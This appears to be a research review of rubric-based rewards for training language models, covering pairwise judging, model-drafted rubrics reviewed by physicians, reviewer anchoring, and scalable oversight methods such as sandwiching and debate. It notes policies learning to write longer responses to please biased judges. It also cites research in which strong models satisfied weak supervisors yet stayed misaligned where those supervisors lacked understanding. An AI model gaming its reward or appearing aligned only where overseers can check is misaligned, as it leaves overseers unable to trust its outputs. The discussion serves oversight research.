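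| Reward | Expert criteria, score | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.6 | 34.7% | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 36.2% | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 40.9 | 33.6% | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (starting model) | 41.4 | 37.6% | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 41.5 | 38.1% | 55.0% | 30.4% |

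The score in the first column uses only experts' criteria for prompts outside the training set, so the policy didn't gain simply by meeting criteria that o3-mini had written. Reading pairs of responses also worked better than reading single responses, though only slightly on the experts' criteria. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond over human-written rubrics alone is at most four of 198 questions. A policy that scores 41.5 is far from passing everything, so the experiment shows that comparisons can improve an expert rubric but doesn't show whether they still help once responses meet all of its criteria.

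### Writing a rubric for one set of responses

DynamicRubric drops the fixed rubric altogether. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent trained a generator that reads all eight responses to a prompt and writes weighted criteria for that set. A separate model then marks every response against them. Part of the generator's reward measures how well its criteria separate the responses:

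$$D=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

where the *v* with a bar is the share of responses that meet criterion *m*. The product is 0.25 for a criterion that four of the eight responses meet, 0.11 if seven do, and 0 if all do.

This part of the reward doesn't depend on which responses rank higher, because swapping every "yes" and "no" would reverse the ranking but leave *D* unchanged. The generator therefore earns a second reward if its criteria put a separate list of responses to the same prompt into a known order. A Bradley–Terry formula scores each pair in that list. The generator isn't shown the list, but someone must already have ranked it correctly.

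With Qwen3-8B as both generator and policy, the trained policy won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 58.5% for training with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model and 38.5% for the untrained policy. DynamicRubric also came first on three other benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation. In a second round of training, a generator updated on the policy's latest responses improved the policy more than the first-round generator did, which supports the idea that criteria become outdated as a policy improves. Tencent now uses a model trained this way in WeChat's search service.

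In one of the study's examples, two responses estimated the angular momentum of a hurricane, and one got the wrong answer because it assumed an implausibly fast rotation. The untrained generator's criteria rewarded steps, a formula and the right format, so both responses scored 15 points. The trained generator's criteria gave the better response 53 points and the other 24.

Most of the criteria shown reward visible work, such as stating the values used or discussing a constant in the formula. None directly tests whether the rotation speed is plausible. The generator is instructed to avoid criteria that need outside factual knowledge to check. Criteria written this way would probably miss a wrong dose, as the physicians' rubrics that Farrow and colleagues tested often did.

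### Professionals as judges

Human experts can make the comparisons too, as OpenAI's physician panel did for health answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, also at OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience contributed 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human's without being told which was which.

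Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work judged as good as the professional's or better. That score dates from October 2025, and current models are considerably stronger.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time. If one piece of work is always better and experts make mistakes independently, each expert recognizes the better work about 82% of the time. If experts share a bias, the same agreement rate would mean they are right less often.

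Patwardhan and colleagues say win rates have no upper limit, because once models win nearly every comparison, testers can replace the human's work with a stronger model's. Win rates then have room to rise again, but the new ones can't be compared with the old ones, just as scores from before and after a rubric change can't be compared.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. At that pace, an expert would need more than 28 hours to rank eight responses to one prompt by comparing every pair. Professionals can therefore check a model judge on a sample, but training has to rely on the judge for nearly all comparisons.

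### When the preferred response is not the better one

A comparison helps only if the judge can recognize the better response, and a response can look capable without being correct. In one physics example from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, the judge twice preferred the stronger model's solution because it included a derivation. The derivation contained a false statement about a sum of squares, which the judge missed both times.

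Judges can also misread an unfamiliar kind of model. Judges from late 2024 badly underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025 when comparing mathematics solutions. The mean squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three others. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the larger error, so the unfamiliar format was probably only part of the problem. More comparisons don't fix a consistent bias like this, and in a few settings the predictions got worse as the researchers added questions.

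Length is a more familiar bias, and it strongly affected the AlpacaEval results above. Training on human-written rubrics raised the policy's win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the length-adjusted rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%, so the apparent improvement came almost entirely from longer responses. Adding criteria from pairs raised the adjusted rate to at most 31.5%, a much smaller gain than in the unadjusted rate, which reached 55.0%. If the reward came from a judge with this bias, the policy would learn to write longer responses. Format matters to human judges as well. In GDPval, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors.

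Pairwise grading can also produce a training signal when there should be none. If the judge compares each pair among eight responses once and must choose a winner, the 28 wins can't be divided equally, because each response would need three and a half. The rewards therefore differ even if all eight responses are equally good, and GRPO's normalization scales these chance differences up to the size of real ones. Allowing ties helps if the judge uses them.

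A ranking also doesn't show whether the best response is good enough. Suppose every response to the tick question tells the patient to wait for a blood test, and some also list the warning signs. The judge will rightly prefer those that list them, and GRPO will reinforce the bad advice along with the warning signs. Training on the rubric score would do the same, but the scores would be 0.52 with the warning signs and 0.36 without, low enough for a trainer to see that something was wrong. Bradley–Terry strengths have no fixed zero, so they would look the same for eight excellent responses as for eight dangerous ones.

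A loss is equally hard to interpret. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29% of their verdicts, and better than the human's in 23%.

### Using the rubric as a minimum

A trainer could combine the two methods by using the rubric to set a minimum and comparing only the responses that meet it. For the tick question, the minimum might be to identify probable Lyme disease, send the patient to a clinician within days, and not advise waiting for a blood test. A response that falls short gets 0, and one that passes gets 1 plus the share of comparisons it wins against the other passing responses.

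The table applies this to four responses from earlier examples, using a hypothetical judge's ranking of E, C, B, A. The judge places B above A because B's warning signs make it look more thorough.

| Response | Advantage, full rubric | Advantage, comparison only | Advantage, minimum plus comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: presents three suitable drugs | +0.18 | +1.34 | +1.18 |
| C: names only doxycycline | +1.35 | +0.45 | +0.51 |
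| A: omits the warning signs | −0.06 | −1.34 | −0.17 |
| B: advises waiting for a blood test | −1.47 | −0.45 | −1.52 |

The full rubric undervalues E because its criterion on doxycycline is too narrow, and comparison alone ranks B's bad advice above A's incomplete advice. The hybrid avoids both mistakes. It also never rewards the less bad of two failing responses, so a group in which every response fails gives no signal. Using the ordinary rubric score for responses below the minimum would restore that signal, but it would also reward the less bad of two failing responses again.

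A wrong minimum criterion does more harm than a wrong criterion in an ordinary rubric, because a response can't make up for failing it by earning points elsewhere. Narrow criteria don't belong in the minimum either. Once every response passes, the reward depends entirely on the judge, including its preference for longer responses and any errors it overlooks.

Rezaei and colleagues' method is a different kind of hybrid. It keeps all the experts' criteria and adds new ones, but points from the new criteria can offset a failure on the experts' criteria. Its advantage over direct comparison is that the new criteria are written down, so specialists can read them and delete the bad ones instead of reviewing the judge's verdicts pair by pair.

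## Rubrics drafted by models and reviewed by experts

Some projects have a model draft the whole rubric and ask specialists to review and correct it. This saves the specialists time. It could also make the reward less limited by what they know, because a draft may contain a requirement they would not have thought of. But they then have to judge criteria they could not have written, and may accept them too readily.

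### From draft to approved criterion

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan and records every decision. Translation alone wasn't enough, because many criteria depend on another country's health system. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 told a person with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The response scored 0.51 on the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 on the adapted one.

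The team worked in four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 searched the web and drafted a Japanese version of every criterion. It gave its reasons and cited sources such as government agencies, medical societies and package inserts.
2. A specialist compared the draft with the original criterion and a plain machine translation. The specialist could accept the draft, keep the translation, write a new version or delete the criterion, and could also add criteria or change points.
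3. Two other physicians independently marked each criterion as fine, in need of a minor or major fix, or fit for deletion. They didn't know whether a model or a specialist had written it.
4. A group of the researchers, including physicians, settled every objection.

The plan allowed 30 minutes per case for the specialist and 15 for each reviewer, or about 80 hours of physicians' time in total.

### What the physicians changed

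Specialists accepted most of the drafts and rewrote few criteria themselves:

| Specialist's choice | Criteria | Share | At least one reviewer objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the model's draft | 831 | 80.7% | 5.0% |
| Keep the machine translation | 149 | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Write a new version | 45 | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Delete the criterion | 5 | 0.5% | – |

Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the resulting criteria without changes.

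The 80.7% includes 126 drafts identical to the machine translation. Where the two differed, specialists chose the draft 79% of the time. Reviewers objected to retained translations almost three times as often as to accepted drafts. This favors the drafts, but the specialists decided which criteria kept the translation, so the two groups of criteria may have differed in difficulty.

More of the defects that reviewers found came from the physicians' original criteria than from the model's drafts. Of 67 flagged items, Hisada and colleagues traced about a third to the original physician-written HealthBench criteria, about 18 to the model's drafts and about five to the translation. One original criterion deducted 8 points for telling the user what to do while an ambulance is on its way. Another gave 10 points to a response that "incorrectly states" that a herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines,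 although that statement is correct.

A faithful draft preserves such mistakes, but the model flagged five cases for human review, and a physician later revised or deleted the criterion in four of them.

Only the physicians caught clinical redundancy and over-specification. A rubric on leg cramps, for example, gave 9 points for advising a medical visit if the cramps persisted and deducted 9 for failing to advise it, so it scored the same advice twice. Over-specified drafts added requirements that the original criterion didn't have, which can make a sound criterion narrow.

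Physicians also made all the changes to points and structure. The model was told not to change points or add, delete, merge or split criteria, so this doesn't show that it couldn't have made those changes.

The physicians made few late corrections, but those corrections mattered for grading. When a grader applied the translated and final rubrics to the same responses, its verdicts differed on 28.3% of the criteria changed in the last two steps, compared with 7.3% when grading identical criteria twice.

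### Good drafts or anchored reviewers

High acceptance could mean that the drafts were good, or that the physicians were anchored to them, meaning that they tended to stay close to the first answer they saw. Hisada and colleagues added the two independent reviewers partly to guard against anchoring. But the reviewers also read a finished text instead of writing their own, so they could be anchored too.

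A specialist can accept a draft without resolving its problems. In one case, a breastfeeding woman on an antidepressant asks how to time her dose to feel less groggy. The original rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose, and deducted 10 for recommending this without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. The model translated both criteria faithfully and flagged them as conflicting. The specialist accepted the draft anyway, and only a later reviewer pointed out that stopping an antidepressant on one's own risks withdrawal and relapse.

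The reviewers also rarely objected to the same criterion. They asked for a fix 68 times, on about 65 criteria, so at most about three criteria can have drawn objections from both. If they had objected at random at the same rate, they would have overlapped on about one. Some objections were probably matters of taste, but a third reviewer might well have found more defects. The reviewers had fifteen minutes for about 13 criteria, or little more than a minute per criterion, and they graded a model's response in the same session.

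Experiments with people checking a model's answers give more reason for concern. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people without relevant expertise judge answers to two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. In the second of two studies, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They first estimated which answer was right, then read GPT-4's answer, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

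After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. The freelancers may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's argument.

Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but these didn't improve their judgment. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the other half and 73% for ten people who did their research without seeing GPT-4's answer. Experts considered only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions likely to be useful. This matters for drafts that cite sources, because a reviewer who opens only the cited pages sees only the evidence the drafting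 model selected.

The study's participants were not specialists, and the models were much weaker than current ones. A physician reviewing a criterion about a familiar disease can compare it with what they already know. The study more closely resembles the review of criteria that go beyond the reviewer's knowledge, which are the ones a stronger model could most usefully contribute.

### Why reviewers miss what isn't there

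A missing criterion is harder for a specialist to notice than a false one, because the specialist has to think of it rather than just read it and recognize the error. Suppose a model drafts the tick rubric but leaves out the four-point criterion on warning signs. A reviewer reads the other five, finds them correct and approves them all. The acceptance rate is 100%, but the policy gets no reward for mentioning a drooping face or fainting.

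The reviewer could find the gap by answering the patient's question independently and comparing the answer with the draft. But that would use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

In the Japanese project, specialists rejected or deleted 199 of the 1,030 drafts but added only one criterion. The final version contains ten criteria that the translation lacked, so most of the additions came from later steps. These numbers don't show how many criteria were missing, since the physicians who wrote HealthBench had already decided what each rubric should cover. A model that starts from the prompt alone has more chances to leave something out.

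### Choosing between expert and model rubrics

Reviewers are less likely to be anchored if they compare two finished rubrics without knowing who wrote them. Lee and colleagues ran such a comparison for FinAutoRubric, their system for financial research. Specialists write general guidance for the system instead of reviewing each rubric, and models and code apply that guidance to every question. GPT-5.6 Sol researches the expected answer and drafts the criteria. Claude Opus 5 reopens every source and recalculates every value. A person steps in only if a rubric fails the system's checks.

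For each of 45 benchmark questions, three analysts chose the rubric they would rather use for grading:

| Preferred rubric | Judgments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FinAutoRubric's | 107 | 79% |
| Experts' | 21 | 16% |
| Neither | 7 | 5% |

Each analyst significantly preferred the system's rubrics overall. All three chose them on 23 questions, and a majority preferred the experts' rubric on only five. Confirmed errors in some expert rubrics may partly explain this preference.

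The comparison has weaknesses. The analysts work for the organization that built the system and may share its standards. The two kinds of rubric also used different point scales, so an analyst could learn to tell them apart. The preference was not significant for every analyst on every benchmark. On BigFinanceBench questions, for example, one analyst chose each kind of rubric six times.

The analysts preferred the system's rubrics even though these left out many of the experts' criteria. On BigFinanceBench, the system's rubrics matched 61% of the experts' criteria, including the expected value. On FrontierFinance, they matched only 41%, yet the analysts rarely chose the expert rubrics there. Lee and colleagues point out that those expert rubrics list many facts that the question doesn't request, so some of the omissions may be improvements. But someone who reviews a single draft can't find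 omissions by comparing it with a second rubric, as these analysts could.

The experiment also gives some evidence that a model's rubric can leave a stronger model room to improve. On a separate set of 100 questions, the newer GPT-6 Astra earned 77.3% of the points on rubrics written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol could search for sources and run calculations, so it didn't have to rely on its own knowledge. But models graded the answers, and no expert checked whether Astra lost the other 22.7% because of its own mistakes or because of errors in the rubrics.

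### Letting models do the reviewing

Reviews by models clearly changed FinAutoRubric's output. Without them, the share of matched expert criteria on BigFinanceBench fell from 61% to 42%.

*APTER* tested whether such a review also improves training. Physicians wrote a framework of 50 general criteria for medical answers. For each question, models selected the relevant criteria and made them specific, and an auditor and a refiner then corrected the drafts. Their corrections reduced the average rubric from 4.8 criteria to 4.1. Qwen3-8B scored 48.2% on 500 HealthBench prompts when trained with the drafts and 50.5% when trained with the corrected rubrics. In a parallel mathematics experiment, the corrected rubrics raised the score on a set of competition problems from 36.7% to 41.6%.

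A single pair of runs per subject can't establish the size of the effect, but the results suggest that the step removed real defects. They don't show that it caught false medical claims, because the auditor checked whether criteria were clear, assessable, relevant and free of overlap, but not whether they were true.

Human experts in this system only inspect samples. When they disagree with the grader's verdict, they determine whether the fault lies in the response, the grader, the specific rubric or the general criterion behind it. Correcting a general criterion improves every later rubric that uses it, and a mistake in one affects all of those rubrics until someone finds it.

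### When related models share a mistake

Models from the same family tend to learn from similar data, so they can have the same misconceptions. If they draft the rubric, grade the responses and are trained on the resulting grades, a mistake they share may go undetected.

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 criteria, and 50 are false because of the model's misconceptions. A policy from an unrelated model family shares 5 of these misconceptions, so its accurate responses fail the other 45 false criteria, and specialists who examine the failures can find those criteria. A policy from the same family as the drafting model shares 40 of the misconceptions, so its responses fail only 10 of the false criteria. They pass the other 40, which specialists would miss if they examined only failures.

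Training can then make the mistake worse, as with any false criterion that only some responses meet. A related grader that is allowed to credit equivalent answers could accept variations of the same error. If developers use the trained policy to draft new rubrics, it will probably repeat the mistake more consistently than the original model did.

Omissions shared by the models are even harder to detect. For example, if the drafter's rubric doesn't require a warning and the policy doesn't give one, a related judge that compares whole responses may not detect that the warning is missing.

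Related models can also agree on choices that are neither right nor wrong, such as which of two accounting conventions to use. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 earned the two highest scores on FinAutoRubric's questions, and they belong to the same families as the models that wrote and reviewed the rubrics. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the two models, though Astra may have come first because it is a stronger model.

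### Checking the reviewers

Specialists could write down their own criteria before they see the model's draft. The freelancers in the confirmation-bias study still showed the bias after making an estimate first, but most of them had little knowledge to base their estimates on. Comparing a specialist's list with the draft also reveals omissions in both.

Comparing a specialist's own list with the model's draft can also give a rough estimate of how many points both missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the specialist lists 8 valid points, the draft contains 10, and 6 appear in both. The specialist thought of 6 of the draft's 10 points, or 60%. If the specialist thinks of 60% of all valid points, there are about 8/0.6 = 13 in total. The two lists contain 12 different points, so about one is missing from both. If the specialist and the model tend to miss the same points,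 the true number is higher. Doing this for a random sample of prompts would show how often drafts leave something out, while keeping most of the time they save.

A trainer could test the reviewers directly by inserting false criteria into some drafts, removing valid ones from others, and counting how many of these changes the reviewers catch. Farrow and colleagues tested rubrics in a similar way, by inserting errors into medical answers. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 false criteria but only 4 of 20 omissions, the trainer would know that their approval is weak evidence that a rubric is complete.

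The same test can estimate how many false criteria remain. If the reviewers also found 40 false criteria that the model wrote itself, a catch rate of 80% implies that it wrote 50, so 10 are left. With only 20 inserted errors, however, the number left could be anywhere from about 4 to almost 30. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own plausible mistakes, in which case the test would overstate the share that reviewers catch. None of the three projects reports such a test.

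Reviewers could also read the case against a criterion along with the case for it. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a model before choosing between two answers, and half of them first read arguments for both answers. Reading both arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but those who did were more often right when the model was wrong. For the tick rubric, a second model could argue that requiring doxycycline is too narrow because amoxicillin also works, which would give the specialist a specific objection to assess.

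Using a different model family for each role reduces the risk of shared mistakes, but none of these studies measured by how much. FinAutoRubric's reviews helped, but the paper didn't compare them with reviews from the writing model's own family. Different families also learn from many of the same texts, so they may all repeat an error that is common in the medical literature. A physician who asks an AI assistant to check a draft also gets less independent advice if the assistant runs on the model that wrote it.

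## Whether expert rubrics are a method of scalable oversight

When specialists approve a criterion they could not have written, they are already supervising a model that knows more than they do, at least on that point. Scalable oversight aims to make such supervision reliable. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance.

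The definition suggests a test for expert rubrics. As the policy improves and the supervisors stay the same, the rubric reward should keep ranking better responses above worse ones. Suppose the policy writes two responses to each of many prompts, and one of each pair is truly better. These invented figures show how a rubric could fail:

| Policy | Better response scores higher | Tie | Worse response scores higher | Difference |
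|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the authors | 70% | 20% | 10% | +60 points |
| Near the authors' level | 25% | 65% | 10% | +15 points |
| Beyond the authors | 8% | 80% | 12% | −4 points |

As rubrics saturate, correct rankings become ties, but wrong and narrow criteria still produce reversed rankings. In the last row, the worse response gets the higher reward slightly more often than the better one does. Rubrics pass the test only if correct rankings continue to clearly outnumber reversed ones.

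The supervisors may use any help that would still exist if the policy were the strongest model available. They can consult the policy itself, but not a stronger model. RARE's results therefore don't count, because GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria for a much weaker policy. Improving the policy isn't enough to pass either, since training may only draw out what the policy already knows, as may have happened in Goel and colleagues' research-planning experiment.

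### Sandwiching

Nobody can run this test directly on a model that surpasses every expert, because nobody could check the result. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a substitute called sandwiching. Researchers choose a model that knows more about a task than one group of people but less than a group of experts. The less knowledgeable group supervises the model without help from the experts or from anything they have already written. The experts' only role is to evaluate the result at the end.

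Bowman and colleagues describe this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to improve the model until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because experts will not be able to point out mistakes once models surpass them.

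With rubrics, the experiment could work as follows:

1. General practitioners write rubrics for questions about infectious diseases. They can consult the policy, but not specialists, textbooks or treatment guidelines.
2. One copy of the policy trains on these rubrics, a second on specialists' rubrics, and a third on general guidelines alone. The policy's starting model grades all three.
3. Specialists rate the three policies' responses without seeing any rubric.
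4. The researchers repeat the experiment with stronger starting models and the same general practitioners.

Suppose the specialists give average ratings of 50 to the policy trained on guidelines, 62 to the one trained on the general practitioners' rubrics and 70 to the one trained on specialists' rubrics. The general practitioners' rubrics then provide (62 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 60% of the benefit of the specialists' rubrics. If this share falls toward zero as the starting model improves, rubrics fail the test, even if every policy improves during training.

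None of the rubric experiments described so far uses sandwiching. The experiment by Goel and colleagues comes close because human experts judged the final plans, but its rubrics came from published research papers, which are a form of expert help that sandwiching would exclude.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. The researchers did not train the assistant further, and they used answer keys in place of experts.

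| Answers from | Exam questions (MMLU) | Reading a long story in 5 minutes (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the assistant did better together than either did alone. But participants saw the correct answer after each question, and real supervisors of a stronger model would not. They were also overconfident. On the 84 exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time. Rubric authors with the same overconfidence would stop revising too early.

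### The case that rubrics scale

Chen and colleagues predict that as models become more capable, rubrics will be "the enduring bridge between human intentions and machine behavior". The best argument for this is that people can state requirements they couldn't fulfill themselves. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench Professional, but physicians' responses earned less than half the points. People's goals also don't become outdated when models improve. A patient with Lyme disease will still want to recover, avoid side effects and understand the advice.

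The criteria that stay valid longest are also the hardest to grade. "Recommends the treatment most likely to cure this patient" remains a good criterion however capable the policy becomes, but grading it requires knowing which treatment that is. "Names doxycycline" is easy to grade but becomes outdated as soon as a better drug exists. The specialist can always state the intention, but the reward also depends on someone knowing whether a response fulfills it.

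Chen and colleagues' prediction also covers more than expert rubrics. They describe a progression from rubrics for evaluation, to rubrics for training, to rubrics that models develop during their own training. Rubrics could therefore remain in use after experts stop writing them.

### The case that rubrics stop at the expert level

On a second view, rubrics are a tool for raising models to the level of experts. A useful criterion about a particular patient names the drug, the dose or the exception, so its author has to know the answer. Once the policy knows it too, the rubric has served its purpose. Raising models to that level would still be very valuable, since most patients can't easily consult a specialist.

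The closest published arguments are about answer keys rather than rubrics. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) cites two 2026 analyses as arguing that hard answer keys become unaffordable or impossible once models exceed the people who write the keys.

The argument about cost comes from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They model how well a question distinguishes between the best models as

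$$d=\phi(\theta-c)\,(1-z)$$

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is the extent to which developers or models already know the question. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty and ability are equal, because every model solves much easier questions and fails much harder ones. Similarly, rubric criteria contribute most to the training signal when about half of the responses meet them.

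As models improve, new questions are informative only if they are harder. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises ever more steeply, because few professionals combine deep expertise with skill in designing tests and an understanding of how models fail. A question that costs $500 today would cost $5,500 after ten steps in model ability if each step added $500, but $512,000 if each step doubled the cost.

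Esposito and Zhang's evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training. On average, they earned 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. So difficult evaluation work costs more, but not nearly enough to make it unaffordable, and the data don't show how pay changes as models improve. micro1 also benefits if its customers believe that experts are scarce. Esposito and Zhang don't identify a point at which costs become prohibitive, so "unaffordable" is a stronger claim than their model supports.

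Rising costs would affect training more than benchmarks in one respect, because training needs rubrics for thousands of prompts. But rubrics should be cheaper to extend than answer keys, since a specialist can add a harder criterion to an existing prompt's rubric without writing a new question.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that answer keys may become impossible to write. They describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can't do one or more of the following: reliably write questions that challenge the best models, verify the reference answers, evaluate complete answers, or tell a hard question from a defective one.

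The inability to verify reference answers is probably the most serious of these for rubrics. A rubric author who can't tell whether a reference answer is right can't know whether the criteria based on it are true. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues suggests that experts have not generally reached this point. The physicists could still repair nearly all the defective questions in one benchmark, and their difficulty was the amount of work involved.

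### The case for rubrics as a minimum

A third view is that rubrics should cover known requirements and safety, while other methods judge whatever goes beyond these. For example, advising a patient to ignore a drooping face is dangerous no matter how much else the model knows. On this view, saturation is the desired result, because every response should meet the minimum requirements.

Dong and colleagues propose a similar division for benchmarks that test agents on programming and data science. A result first has to pass a fixed check, and a measured quantity then determines its score:

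$$s=G\cdot\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

*G* is 1 if the result passes the check and 0 otherwise. *J* is the measured quantity, such as a program's speed, and the other two values of *J* are for a simple baseline and an expert's solution. If the expert's program is 4 times as fast as the baseline and the agent's is 16 times as fast, the agent scores log 16/log 4 = 2. The expert's program scores 1, so a better solution can score above 1.

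In a test on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the ten best models were statistically tied when they were scored only on whether they matched the median human. They were still tied when they also got partial credit for scores below the median human's. Giving credit for scores above the median human's separated the models into three groups.

Like the second of these methods, a rubric gives partial credit up to a maximum and none beyond it. Dividing the existing points more finely would therefore probably not help once responses reach the maximum. However, the ALE-Bench result concerns differences between models, not between one model's responses. On MLE-bench, pass/fail grading still separated the best models into four groups, while the uncapped score separated them into only three. Credit for exceeding an expert's level seems to help mainly after models have reached that level.

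Advice to patients usually can't be scored on a single quantity, the way a program can be scored on its speed. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that work graded with rubrics, as in GDPval, has neither a fixed check nor a single quantity to measure. A rubric could serve as the check, but the trainer would still need a way to score the responses that pass.

The third view is the easiest to defend because it claims the least. Some other method would still have to supervise what a model knows beyond the experts. Meeting the minimum is also weak evidence about the rest of an answer. Jin and colleagues cite research in which strong models satisfied weak supervisors on prompts the supervisors understood but remained misaligned on prompts they did not understand.

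### Can authors keep specifying more than models can do?

The optimistic view holds only if experts remain better at specifying good answers than the policy is at producing them. For now they often are, since even GPT-6 Astra misses many of the points in physicians' rubrics. But if the experts stay the same while the policy keeps improving, any fixed lead will eventually run out, so the size of the lead affects how long rubrics remain useful but doesn't show whether they scale.

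People also often discover a requirement only when they read an answer, like the programmers who changed their criteria while grading. A rubric written in advance can therefore miss requirements its author would later recognize, even while the author is still more capable than the policy. Letting authors revise their rubrics would help as long as they could still see what makes one strong answer better than another.

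Sandwiching could reveal when experts' ability to specify criteria falls behind the models. General practitioners would read answers from increasingly strong models and add criteria, and specialists would judge which additions were valid. If the general practitioners stopped adding valid criteria while the specialists still saw important differences between the answers, the general practitioners would have reached that point.

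### Does help from a model add knowledge?

Help from a model could keep rubric writers ahead for longer, and the results of Bowman and colleagues seem to support this. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the exam data, they found that people were less often right on questions where they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They suggest that the gains may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the others. Accuracy may also have been lower in longer conversations because the questions were harder.

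A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. A person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did without help. The assistant was also right 57% of the time when it answered directly. If the person relies on it for every answer they don't know, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%, almost exactly the observed result. This assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the assistant does equally well on all questions, so the close match may be a coincidence.

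If the explanation is right, the person's contribution shrinks as the assistant improves:

| Assistant's accuracy | Person and assistant together | Gain over the assistant alone |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 75% | 18 points |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. When the AI system was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the system alone. A specialist who overrules a better model's criteria could similarly make the reward worse, while one who accepts them all adds nothing. If the policy wrote those criteria, it is then rewarded only for meeting its own standards. To contribute, the specialist needs either knowledge the model lacks or a way to check its output.

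### Can outcomes settle disputed criteria?

When a strong policy consistently fails a criterion, either the policy or the criterion's author may be wrong. If argument doesn't resolve the disagreement, evidence about patient outcomes could. With such evidence, a rubric could also include knowledge its author lacked, as rubrics based on finished research projects do.

Such evidence is expensive. If doxycycline cures 90% of patients and a new drug cures 93%, a trial would need about 1,350 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial might be worth the cost, because its result could be used to correct hundreds of rubrics that name the wrong drug. But nobody will run a trial to settle a minor criterion, such as whether a reply should suggest photographing the rash.

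In other fields, outcomes are quick and cheap to check. A computer can measure a program's speed in seconds, so a trainer can reward speed directly without an expert specifying how to achieve it. Checking criteria against outcomes is therefore most useful when an outcome takes too much time or money to measure for every response but can still settle a general question. If many important criteria can be checked this way, rubrics could keep improving beyond their authors' original knowledge. Otherwise, that knowledge remains the limit on most prompts.

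### What the human must know

The main proposals for scalable oversight require different knowledge from the person supervising:

| Method | What the human must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | What a good answer must contain, before seeing it | The author doesn't anticipate an important quality or error |
| Debate | Which of two opposing arguments is sounder | A false argument is more persuasive |
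| Assisted critique | Whether a particular alleged error is real | No critic mentions the error |
| Outcome verification | Which results matter and how to measure them | Effects are slow, rare or unmeasured |

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a human chooses between them. For the tick question, one copy might argue for doxycycline while the other cites a trial in which amoxicillin worked equally well. The physician doesn't need to know about the trial already, but has to judge whether it supports the claim.

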